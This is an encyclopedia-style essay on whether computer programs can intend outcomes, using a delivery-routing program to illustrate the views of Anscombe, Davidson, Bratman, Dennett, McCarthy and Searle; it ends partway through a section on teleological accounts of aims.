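# Whether computer programs can intend outcomes, and why agent designers often set the question aside

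## What it means to intend an outcome

In the philosophy of action, an intention is a state of being set on bringing about an outcome, and it guides what its owner plans and does. People often speak as if computer programs had intentions, saying that a chess program "wants" to trade queens or that a phone "is trying" to find a signal. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such statements are ever literally true, in good part because they have different ideas of what intending is.

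Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to assign parcels to vans and choose their routes. Van 12 is carrying a parcel that a hospital needs by five o'clock when a fallen tree closes a bridge on its route. Within a second, the program finds another route through a tunnel and sends it to the driver's screen. The dispatcher remarks that the program "is trying to get that parcel there by five". We understand how the program does this. It uses a stored deadline, a road map, a feed of closures and a procedure that compares routes. But it is unclear whether the dispatcher has stated a fact about the program.

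A member of the public asked whether a computer that is waiting for a signal before it runs some code intends to run it. In reply, the philosopher Louise Antony (2012) pointed out that the asker had described the computer as "trying" to run the code, and that trying already involves intending. She added that the waiting makes no difference, since a person may intend to type a letter an instant before typing it and intend to write a paper months before starting. The answer depends on what an intention is and what a thing must be like to have one.

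### Wanting, predicting and causing

A person can want to do something without intending to do it. Someone can reasonably want both to finish a report tonight and to go to the cinema tonight, even if there is only time for one, but it would be irrational to intend both. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing. Philosophers mostly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, if only in the thin sense in which a person reluctantly doing a duty wants to. The routing program has a rough counterpart to this difference between wanting and intending. It scores every route for time, fuel and tolls, and nearly every route scores well on at least one of these, but the program hasn't chosen a route just because it has given it a good score for tolls.

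Predicting is hard to separate from intending because people often use the same form of words for both. "I'm going to be late" and "I'm going to take the train" are both statements about the speaker's future. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by how a speaker could justify them. A speaker would give evidence for a prediction, but would justify an expression of intention by giving reasons for acting. In Davidson's example, a sailor sees a squall coming, does not want the boat to capsize, and believes that reefing the mainsail will prevent it. Those are his reasons for reefing, but taken by themselves they are not evidence that he will reef.

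Anscombe also compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. The delivery firm's route sheet works like the shopper's list, so when van 12 strays from it, the error is in the van's movements. The firm's tracking log works like the detective's list, so when it places the van in the wrong street, the error is in the log.

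Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. *Davidson on pure intending* (Speaks 2009) gives a case of belief without intention, in which an unwilling addict may be quite sure he will take the drug. Intention without belief is more disputed. Davidson describes someone who presses hard on the page to make ten legible carbon copies but has no confidence that it is working. If the copies do come out, Davidson says, he made them intentionally. Paul Grice thought intention did require belief, since "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not be there" sounds like something a speaker ought to take back. Davidson answered that such a speaker misleads the listener without saying anything false. If Grice is right, no program could intend a delivery to which it assigned a forty per cent chance.

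Causing an outcome is not enough to intend it. The fallen tree and the program both redirected van 12, but nobody thinks the tree intended to. People also cause many things they do not intend. In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action, which was intentional under some of them but not under "alerting the prowler".

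Intending is easily confused with *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for the property of being about something, which beliefs, sentences and maps share. An intention has to be about an outcome, so a thing without intentionality could have no intentions, but many things with intentionality, such as road maps, don't intend anything. Antony thinks beliefs and desires are functional states (states defined by what they do in a system), so she sees no reason in principle why a computer could not have them. Her objection to the computers of 2012 was that their symbols had only the meaning that designers and users chose to give them. For her, the problem with the dispatcher's remark would be that the string "hospital" in the program's memory is not about a hospital for the program itself.

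### Three uses of one word

Anscombe opened her book by distinguishing three ways we talk about intention. The first is intentional action, as when a van driver turns left on purpose. The second is acting with a further intention, as when he turns left to reach the tunnel. The third is intention for the future, as when he intends at nine in the morning to be at the hospital that afternoon but hasn't yet done anything about it.

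She tied the three together with the question "Why?". An action is intentional if the question applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason", but not if it is "I did not know I was doing that". Her main example is a man who is moving his arm up and down to pump water, and pumping water to replenish the house's supply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that each answer is often a further description of the same action, so the questions reveal an order among the descriptions, and that answers that go beyond what is happening now give the intention with which he acts.

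Davidson at first thought that acting with an intention was the basic case, and that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" did not refer to anything in the agent. He later changed his mind, because someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever deliberating about it, buying a board or trying to build it. There is no action for this intention to describe, so it must be a state of some kind. Davidson saw no reason to deny that such a state, if it exists before an action, is still there during the action. For example, a man writing the word "action" already intends to write the "c" while he is writing the "a".

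Most philosophers have followed him, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a rival view, which Michael Thompson and others developed from Anscombe's book, that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it. People do say "he's visiting the zoo next Thursday" before he has taken a step. But a plan to blink at three tomorrow needs no steps beforehand, and a man who takes a wrong turn seems still to intend to walk home by the shortest route, though he is hardly on the way to doing so.

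An investigator of the routing program would look for different things depending on which view is right. If an intention is a state, the investigator would look for something inside the program, such as the stored hospital deadline, that lasts through the closure and guides what the program does next. If Anscombe is right, the investigator would ask whether "Why?" can get the right kind of answer, and searching the program's memory would not settle that. The program may well print "tunnel, because bridge closed". But Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it, as a driver knows he is turning left without checking the mirror, and it is far from obvious that a line in a log amounts to that kind of knowledge.

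### What an intention does

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, based his account of intention on planning. People cannot work out everything at the moment of action, so they settle some matters early, in sketchy plans, and fill in the details later. Bratman writes in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) that such plans "pose problems of means, filter solutions to those problems, and guide action". Computer scientists quickly took up the idea, and Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned it into specifications for artificial agents in *Intention is choice with commitment*. In lecture slides for computing students, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) explain that intentions guide action in that agents track whether their intentions are succeeding and are inclined to try again when an attempt fails.

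The routing program can be built to do all of this.

- **Ruling out conflicts.** Once van 12 is due at the hospital by five, the program rejects an airport collection at half past four without weighing its merits.
- **Posing the problem of means.** The van has to cross the river somehow, so the program searches for crossings.
- **Guiding re-planning.** When the bridge closes, the route goes and the deadline stays.

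This also distinguishes intentions from desires. On Bratman's account, even the strongest desire need not commit anyone to anything, while an intention tends to persist unless something gives its owner reason to reconsider. A second routing program could keep no commitments and recompute the whole city's schedule from scratch every second. On most afternoons the two programs might send van 12 down the same streets. But the second program never rules out the airport collection; it just keeps ranking other options higher. By Bratman's three roles, only the program with the standing deadline has anything like an intention.

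Filling these roles may not be enough for intention. Bratman also holds that a person's plans should be consistent with one another and with that person's beliefs, and that whoever intends an end should intend the means they think necessary. The review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes these standards as demands of rationality, so that someone who disregards them is incompetent at reasoning about what to do. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that there are any such demands beyond the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. If there are, and the program books van 12 for two places at once, it certainly has a bug, but whether it is also irrational depends on what intention is. Someone with a functional account, on which a state is an intention because of what it does in a system, can say that the bug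 and the irrationality are the same failure. Someone who thinks that intending means being answerable to a standard will want to know what makes the standard the program's own and not just the firm's.

### Aims and side effects

Bratman's best-known example, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, concerns two pilots who want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children in it and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and he knows that his bombs will kill the children too. Both pilots may cause the same number of deaths and be equally certain of them, but Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means of weakening the enemy, while Strategic Bomber only foresees them.

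Terror Bomber's intention to kill the children plays all three roles. He has to work out how to kill them, he must avoid any other step that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, and if they survive, his plan has failed and he has cause to try again. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill them, and if they are away that day, his mission has still gone as planned. Many moralists hold that this difference can make Strategic Bomber's raid permissible and Terror Bomber's not, a principle known as double effect. The Information Philosopher quotes Bratman as saying that his main interest is in the psychology beneath the principle, and one can accept the psychology without the moral conclusion.

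The same contrast can arise when nobody is hurt. The tunnel route takes van 12 down a quiet residential street, and the program's tables include an estimate of the noise. If the residents are out, the plan does not need to change. Now suppose the van carries an advertisement and the firm has set the program to maximise the number of households that see it. The van may take the same street and make the same noise, but the plan now depends on the residents noticing the van. If the street closed, the program would look for another street full of people.

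The word "intentionally" does not neatly follow this distinction. Suppose the man at the pump learns that the water is poisoned but carries on, saying he doesn't care and is only doing his job. Anscombe held that, given this reply, he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that he does, although he does not intend to. Calling a harm intentional may therefore leave open whether anyone was aiming at it.

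### Davidson or Castañeda

Two definitions of intention have had a large part in the argument about machines. Davidson's early one uses the notion of a pro-attitude, which covers any favourable attitude towards an action, from a passing whim to a sense of duty. In the version that Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out, a person does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

1. the person has a pro-attitude towards doing B;
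2. the person believes that by doing A he or she will do B;
3. the attitude and the belief cause the doing of A *in the right way*.

A cook who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste fits this account easily. She wants the stew to taste better, believes sage will improve it, and adds the sage because of that desire and belief.

The last four words of the definition exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go intentionally. A program could go wrong in the same way if the closure alert overloaded a faulty component and the garbled output happened to send van 12 to the tunnel. Davidson said he despaired of spelling out what the right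 way is, and he called the resulting account "incomplete and unsatisfactory".

Hector-Neri Castañeda defines intending to do A as being in a dispositional state of "endorsingly thinking such thoughts as 'I shall do A'". The word "I" is essential here because no description of a person can replace it in that person's thinking. Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was demanding his own capture. Similarly, a routing program can easily store the record "dispatch unit 7 will choose the tunnel", but under Castañeda's definition this cannot amount to an intention unless the program can also grasp that *it* is dispatch unit 7. Lynne Rudder Baker built on this definition to argue that computers cannot act at all.

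The choice of definition can settle whether programs intend outcomes before anyone examines one. Castañeda's account requires self-consciousness, so an engineer who wants to build a machine that intends must first solve the problem of consciousness. On Davidson's account, the machine needs beliefs, pro-attitudes and the proper causal link between them and what it does. Berkich prefers Davidson, partly because he thinks Castañeda asks too much even of people: a caveman who had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose precious seconds to the sabre-toothed tiger. That objection seems weaker than it looks, since a dispositional state need not involve consciously thinking any sentence. Berkich's more useful example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which mapped obstacles and picked their own routes to a destination set by mission control. He calls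 this intention-formation of the crudest sort, and admits that showing beliefs and desires can be computed would take further argument.

Machines don't easily meet Davidson's definition either. He denied that even animals have beliefs. He also later replaced his early account with one on which an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable, as Speaks quotes him, "in the light of all my reasons". A table of route scores does not obviously contain such a judgement. His approach moves the dispute from the word "I" to the words "belief" and "desire", where evidence about particular programs is at least relevant.

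There are three main views of remarks like the dispatcher's. The first is that the remark is a metaphor, or a useful way to predict what the program will do. The second is that the intention is real but belongs to the firm and its programmers, and the program has it only through them. The third and boldest is that some programs behave in ways nobody planned, and that this behaviour shows intentions of their own. Many designers of cooperating programs set the question aside and specify what a commitment has to do in the software, without deciding whether it is a real commitment.

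## The view that intention talk is a metaphor or a tool for prediction

Someone who calls the dispatcher's remark "only a way of talking" could mean that it is false but useful, like saying that the sun goes down. Or they could mean that it is true, because having an intention is nothing more than being something whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing intentions to it. Writers often treat these claims as one, since both start from the usefulness of the talk and neither requires anyone to find an intention inside the machine. But the first implies that the routing program isn't trying to get the parcel to the hospital, whereas on the second it may well be.

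### Naming a program's parts

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) made an early complaint about mental words in computing. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he criticised his colleagues for "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a part of a program does. A programmer who labels a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the program understands. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he was mocking, as Ireson-Paine notes in a summary with the same title.

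This could easily happen at the delivery firm. Suppose a programmer stores the five o'clock deadline in a variable called INTENTION. Anyone who reads the code can then point to that line and say that the program has an intention. But if the programmer renames the variable X17, van 12 still takes the tunnel, so a good argument that the program intends the delivery can't depend on the name. A variable that functioned as an intention would still do so as X17. McDermott's complaint therefore removes a bad argument for intentions in programs, but it isn't an argument against them.

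Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), raised a similar worry about language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. He argued that when people ask such a model who first walked on the Moon, they are in effect asking which words are likely to follow, given the text the model learned from. Shanahan accepted "knows" and "believes" as shorthand, but thought that people forget they are using shorthand when systems are this fluent. He recommended regularly stepping back to recall how the systems work, a caution that also applies to "intends".

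In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that anthropomorphism comes partly from grammar. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker without any argument that it is one. They cite Ibrahim and Cheng, who found that such sentences are becoming more common in computer science abstracts. They also cite Melanie Mitchell's suggestion to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer".

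Freire and colleagues also review a dispute over whether language models intend to communicate. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 did not, because it had no communicative goals or motivations and could not take part in purposeful joint activity. Attah replied that models may have such intentions in a weak sense that requires only some freedom within a system of choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide range of possible outputs settles the question, and they find no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them.

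That is a more careful conclusion than "the talk is false", which requires a standard for real intention that programs fail to meet. Freire and colleagues mention several features that might matter, including whether a system generates its own goals. The routing program does not, because the dispatcher typed in the deadline. But the driver of van 12 got his deadline from the same dispatcher, and he surely intends to make the delivery. A defender of the standard could reply that the driver adopted the goal for his own reasons, such as keeping his job. The standard would then concern why someone adopts a goal rather than who thought of it first.

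In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Will Bridewell, a researcher at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, observes that people describe AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as wanting to win, although nothing in its structure corresponds to a desire. He doesn't think its opponent Lee Sedol was wrong to treat it that way during their match. Lee couldn't work from the implementation, so he had to ask what a rational player trying to win would do. But a description that is good enough for prediction can still be a poor explanation, and Bridewell objects that loose mental language hides how little anyone has explained. If an engineer tells a dispatcher that a route-planning program "didn't want" to use the ring road, the dispatcher still can't tell whether the program rated the road as slow, applied a limit on tolls or had no ring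 road on its map.

### Three ways to predict a machine

The claim that successful prediction is enough comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The strategy always works in principle, but predicting van 12's route this way would mean tracing the currents through every circuit of the firm's server.

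Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that a thing will work as its designers meant it to. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. A programmer who has read the routing code could compare the routes by hand and predict that the program will choose the tunnel. But the design stance only covers designed behaviour. Dennett notes that to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, one has to go back to physics.

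The *intentional stance* is useful when even the design is too complicated to work with. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The dispatcher does this without noticing. The program gets the feed of closures and exists to deliver parcels on time, so it ought to "know" about the bridge and "want" this parcel at the hospital by five. The dispatcher therefore expects it to choose a crossing that gets the van there in time, without needing to know the code.

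Dennett's predictor starts by assuming that the thing believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, which usually cites true beliefs. For example, if the program sends the van to a closed tunnel, the dispatcher may suppose that it believes the tunnel is open because the feed listed it as open. The predictor also assumes at first that the thing is perfectly rational, and revises this downwards when it does something silly. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which introduced the stances through the example of a chess computer, explains how such predictions fail. Predictions from the design stance fail if the machine breaks down, and predictions from the intentional stance can also fail when the machine works exactly as designed, because the design may be poor.

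These steps largely leave out intention as Bratman understands it. They derive the predicted action directly from beliefs and desires, without a step in which the agent settles on a plan and sticks to it. They work equally well for the routing program with a standing deadline and the one without commitments, as long as both send van 12 down the same streets. To justify ascribing a commitment only to the first program, the predictor would need a case in which the commitment changes what the program does, such as an airport collection so lucrative that the second program drops the hospital to take it.

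Dennett's two papers differ on how much successful prediction establishes. In 1971 he wrote that his definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". The predictions would be the same if we called the things we ascribe "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". Someone who thinks the dispatcher's remark is a useful falsehood could accept all of this. By 1981 he held that if the strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implication, which fits the earlier paper better than the later one.

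On the later claim, it is perfectly objective whether something has beliefs, so people can't give a machine beliefs by talking about it in a certain way. Dennett compares the intentional strategy to astrology. If horoscopes reliably predicted what some people did, those people would be "astrological systems", and that would be a fact about them. So far as anyone knows, there are no such people, however popular horoscopes may be. He thinks only someone who uses the intentional strategy can detect beliefs, and only the strategy's success can confirm them.

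### McCarthy's conditions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, distinguished between when it is *legitimate* to ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine and when it is *useful*. The ascription is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it.

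McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. He says it can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy thought this ascription was legitimate but barely useful, because everyone understands thermostats without it. He admitted defending it partly to provoke people who considered such talk intellectually sloppy.

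Mental vocabulary becomes more useful when something breaks. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold. The downstairs controller had actually "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to add that the controller *knew* it couldn't, since nothing in the system registered the failure. He argued that even someone with a program's complete listing may need to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, because its current state may be hard to observe and a full simulation of it and its surroundings could be a billion times too slow.

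McCarthy also tried to state when such an ascription is good. He wrote B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the thermostat, B matches each state with one of its three sentences. Another predicate, β(W, M, B), is true when B is a good account of belief for machine M in world W. A good account meets several criteria. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and include some of their obvious consequences. They should change sensibly as information comes in, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. Finally, if two accounts explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better. This last criterion rules out beliefs for stones, which don't change or do anything.

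These criteria don't guarantee a single right answer. McCarthy compared the problem to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The comparison suggests that simple machines such as thermostats cause so much trouble because, like very short messages, they can be interpreted in many ways.

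McCarthy was more hesitant about intention. He proposed that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He was tempted to make this a definition, but kept it only as a sufficient condition, one axiom among others yet to be written. Even as a sufficient condition, it seems too broad because it counts foreseen side effects as aims. Bratman's Strategic Bomber believes that he will kill the children and that he could turn back, so under this axiom he intends to kill them. McCarthy mentions the philosopher David Armstrong's suggestion of requiring a commitment to getting the thing done "one way or another". This might help, since Strategic Bomber has no such commitment to the deaths.

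McCarthy's account of *deliberate action* is easier to apply. An output is deliberate if the machine would have produced a different one with different intentions. To test this, one changes only the intention in a model of the machine. For example, one could move the hospital deadline from five to seven, keep the map, traffic and tolls the same, and see whether the program still picks the tunnel. If it now picks a slower, cheaper crossing, the choice of the tunnel was deliberate. The result depends on having a model in which one can change the intention separately. McCarthy accepted this, and gave the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. They can settle the question by watching a film because they share a theory of skiing, even though neither could say exactly how the whole world would have differed if the pupil had bent his knees.

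### The very cooperative light switch

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a "(very cooperative) agent" that can pass current whenever it chooses. On this description, the switch transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. *Agents as Intentional Systems*, part of a 1994 survey of theories of software agents, quotes this example and cites Seel's doctoral thesis, which showed more generally that one can consistently give intentional descriptions of even very simple objects resembling automata, abstract machines that pass from state to state by fixed rules.

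This is a serious problem for the claim that prediction is enough. If an intentional description can fit anything, we learn nothing special about the routing program from finding that one fits it. Dennett's own examples don't help, because he says the strategy works on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and even on lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground but sometimes getting tricked. The light switch is no problem for someone who thinks all such talk is false, since they can treat the switch's intentions as one more fiction, though not a very useful one.

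Shoham himself replied that the description of the switch "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical description that predicts everything the switch does. *Agents as Intentional Systems* defines an agent accordingly, as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. McCarthy (1983) argued similarly in a draft on good and bad anthropomorphism. He approved of ascribing human characteristics to a machine when doing so expresses something "that cannot as conveniently be said some other way", but had no sympathy for the person who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and bashes it.

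This deals with the light switch, but the convenience of intention talk depends partly on who is describing the system. The 1994 survey acknowledges that the more people know about a system, the less they need intentional explanations of it. The dispatcher needs to talk about what the routing program is trying to do, while the programmer who wrote it may not. It would be odd if the program had an intention when the dispatcher described it but not when the programmer did, or if the firm could remove the intention by publishing a manual that better explained how the program works.

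Dennett answers that the stance picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone finds it convenient to describe them. He imagines a Martian who can chart the physical paths of everything on Earth but has no notion of belief or desire. An Earthling who has these notions correctly predicts what people will do. Dennett says, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that this success would seem marvellous and inexplicable to anyone without the intentional strategy. The Martian has missed patterns that hold "with great vigor, absorbing physical perturbations". Dennett developed the idea in a 1991 paper, *Real Patterns*, arguing that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it in full, whether or not anyone has come up with that description.

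The routing program and the light switch differ in this way. If the bridge closes, the program sends van 12 through the tunnel. If the tunnel closes too, it uses the ferry, and if the van breaks down, it assigns the parcel to another van. The physical events are different each time, but the parcel still reaches the hospital by five. A description that leaves out the deadline would have to list these cases one at a time. If someone cuts the switch's wire, the current doesn't reach the lamp by another route, and calling the switch cooperative doesn't help us predict anything that the wiring diagram doesn't. The thermostat is somewhere in between. It makes up for an open window by keeping the heat on longer, but it couldn't make up for the stuck valve in McCarthy's house.

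So the light switch doesn't refute Dennett, though his answer makes having an intention a matter of degree. It also leaves a disagreement that more predictions may not settle. AlphaGo's play certainly had a pattern that Lee could follow only by supposing that it was trying to win. In 1981, Dennett held that having a desire amounts to nothing more than having a rich enough pattern of this kind. Someone else might think of a desire or an intention as a state that produces the pattern. On that view, AlphaGo might have the pattern without the state, and one would have to look inside the program to find out.

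### How readily people see intentions

People ascribe intentions on very little evidence. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of moving triangles and circles. As Freire and colleagues recount, viewers saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Later experiments found that even simple patterns of motion can give an impression of something alive and pursuing a goal. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot written by Joseph Weizenbaum, likewise credited it with understanding and empathy because of fairly superficial cues in its replies.

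People do this selectively. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed participants sequences of photographs of the humanoid robot iCub acting in everyday settings. For each sequence, participants rated a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour against a mental one. Their answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanical explanations, but they chose mental ones in a good number of cases. The questionnaire measures which explanation people find more apt, and someone could prefer "iCub wants the ball" because it sounds more natural, without believing that the robot wants anything.

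These findings aren't evidence that the shapes, the chatbot or the robot had intentions, partly because people's answers vary with their own beliefs. Spatola and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, showed participants examples of people interacting with robots and asked how plausible they found various interpretations. The answers were affected by participants' animistic beliefs, meaning beliefs that things such as rivers or machines have a spirit or life of their own. Among East Asian participants, such beliefs were linked to attributing more thought to the robots but not to attributing emotion, while among Western participants they were linked to attributing more emotion but not to attributing thought. These differences came from the viewers, so we can't use them to learn what was going on in the robots.

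The habit also plausibly produces many false alarms. Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, argues that humans have an overactive tendency to detect agents. This tendency may have survived because mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. If he is right, people often see intentions where there are none, and a strong impression of intention is weak evidence for one. The impression can still be correct, as it is when the predator is real.

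Dennett's view depends on whether the resulting predictions come true, not on these impressions themselves. The film is still an awkward case for him, because a viewer who decides that one triangle is chasing another can probably predict where it will go next. The obvious explanation is that Heider and Simmel animated it that way, and if anyone intended a chase, they did.

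## The view that programs only borrow the intentions of living things

If the chase in the film belonged to Heider and Simmel, the aim of getting a parcel to the hospital by five may belong to the delivery firm. The dispatcher typed in the deadline, the firm took the hospital's money, and programmers wrote the code so that vans would meet such deadlines. People really are trying to meet the deadline, and the dispatcher's remark may wrongly attribute their trying to the program. The program would have the intention only in the sense that a shopping list "wants" eggs. Philosophers call such an intention *derived*, or borrowed, because it seems to belong to the artefact but really belongs to its maker or user. An *original* intention is one that a thing has in its own right.

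If programs only borrow our intentions, that would explain why people so naturally speak of them as intending things. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, wrote that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", which is why people say that an automatic door knows when to open. He didn't think this way of speaking showed that the door actually knows anything.

An obvious objection is that living things inherit their aims too, since no spider decided to want flies. But a spider doesn't inherit its aim from someone who already had it, as a program does. The firm wanted the parcel delivered before the program did anything about it, and would still want that if the server burned down. Natural selection produced spiders that catch flies without anyone wanting them to. Spiders that caught flies left more descendants than spiders that didn't, so today's spiders spin webs, and when one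 of them waits for a fly, the aim can't be anyone else's.

This difference doesn't by itself show that programs have no aims of their own. Parents can pass on an ambition to a child, who then has it as fully as they did. Anyone who thinks programs only borrow intentions has to say what it takes to own one and why programs fall short. The main proposals are that owning an intention requires the causal powers of a brain, a history of selection or learning, a stake in one's own survival, or a first-person perspective.

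### Searle's room

Searle argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, although this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's program could give similar answers.

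Searle imagined running the program by hand. In the scenario, he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them.

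Suppose a clerk in the same room runs the routing program by hand. He receives a slip that reads 4471, follows several pages of rules and hands out a slip that reads 902. Outside, van 12 turns towards the tunnel. The clerk intends to hand out the right slip, but he has never heard of the hospital and has no intentions about it. Searle says that a man inside a robot who unknowingly works it by shuffling symbols likewise "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm".

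Applied to intention, the argument has six steps.

1. To intend an outcome, a thing must have a state that is about that outcome.
2. A program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
3. A person can follow any such rules without the symbols being about anything for that person.
4. So running a program is never enough to give something states that are about anything, and never enough to give it intentions.
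5. Brains do produce such states, through their physical and chemical powers.
6. So anything else that has such states must have causal powers equal to those of brains.

Searle concluded that any intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. The six steps show at most that the program isn't enough for intentionality, and a server also has hardware. Searle accepts that other materials might do what brains do. He says Martians might have minds made of different stuff, and he calls this an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. So he needs another premise, that computer hardware lacks the relevant powers. He supports it by arguing that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which he considers plainly the wrong kind of stuff. Perhaps they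 are, but he never identifies the relevant powers, so nobody can examine a chip to find out whether it has them.

At Berkeley, Searle heard the reply that the man in the Chinese room is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the scraps of paper, and that this system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand anything. But this doesn't show that the system understands nothing, because a person can lack something that a system inside him has. A man may not know his blood sugar level, for example, while his pancreas tracks it closely. Searle's better answer is that the inner system would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the part of him that speaks English knows that the stories are about hamburgers. Someone with a functional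 account of the mind will deny this, at least if the rules are rich enough and properly connected to the world, and the thought experiment doesn't settle who is right.

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and asked why a simulation of understanding should be any different. But a program that simulates adding really does add, and Searle credits his desk adding machine with "calculating capacities". Finding a route seems to be like adding, since the driver can take the route that the program finds. It is less clear whether a program that simulates being set on the delivery is really set on it.

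### The right kind of history

One can agree with Searle that rules and symbols aren't enough without thinking that the missing ingredient is chemical. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked for it in a system's history. A heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, but a glacier that stops moving has not. On a widely held explanation, which Patrick Butlin describes in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners to reproduce, and this gives a heart the function of pumping. Philosophers call accounts like this *teleological*, from the Greek for "end" or "purpose", and the same reasoning can be extended to aims.

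1. If something has an aim, there is a standard by which its behaviour can succeed or fail.
2. Its present physical make-up doesn't set such a standard.
3. A history of selection or learning does, because the thing now has certain features on account of what those features did in the past.
4. So nothing has aims of its own without a history of this kind.
5. An ordinary program has its features because programmers chose them.
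6. So the standards that apply to it are theirs.

The third premise needs qualifying. Christopher Boorse described a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because of its effects, but nobody thinks its function is to poison people. Nicholas Shea responds by naming particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, without claiming that functions arise whenever something persists because of its effects. Having an aim also takes more than having a function, since a heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything.

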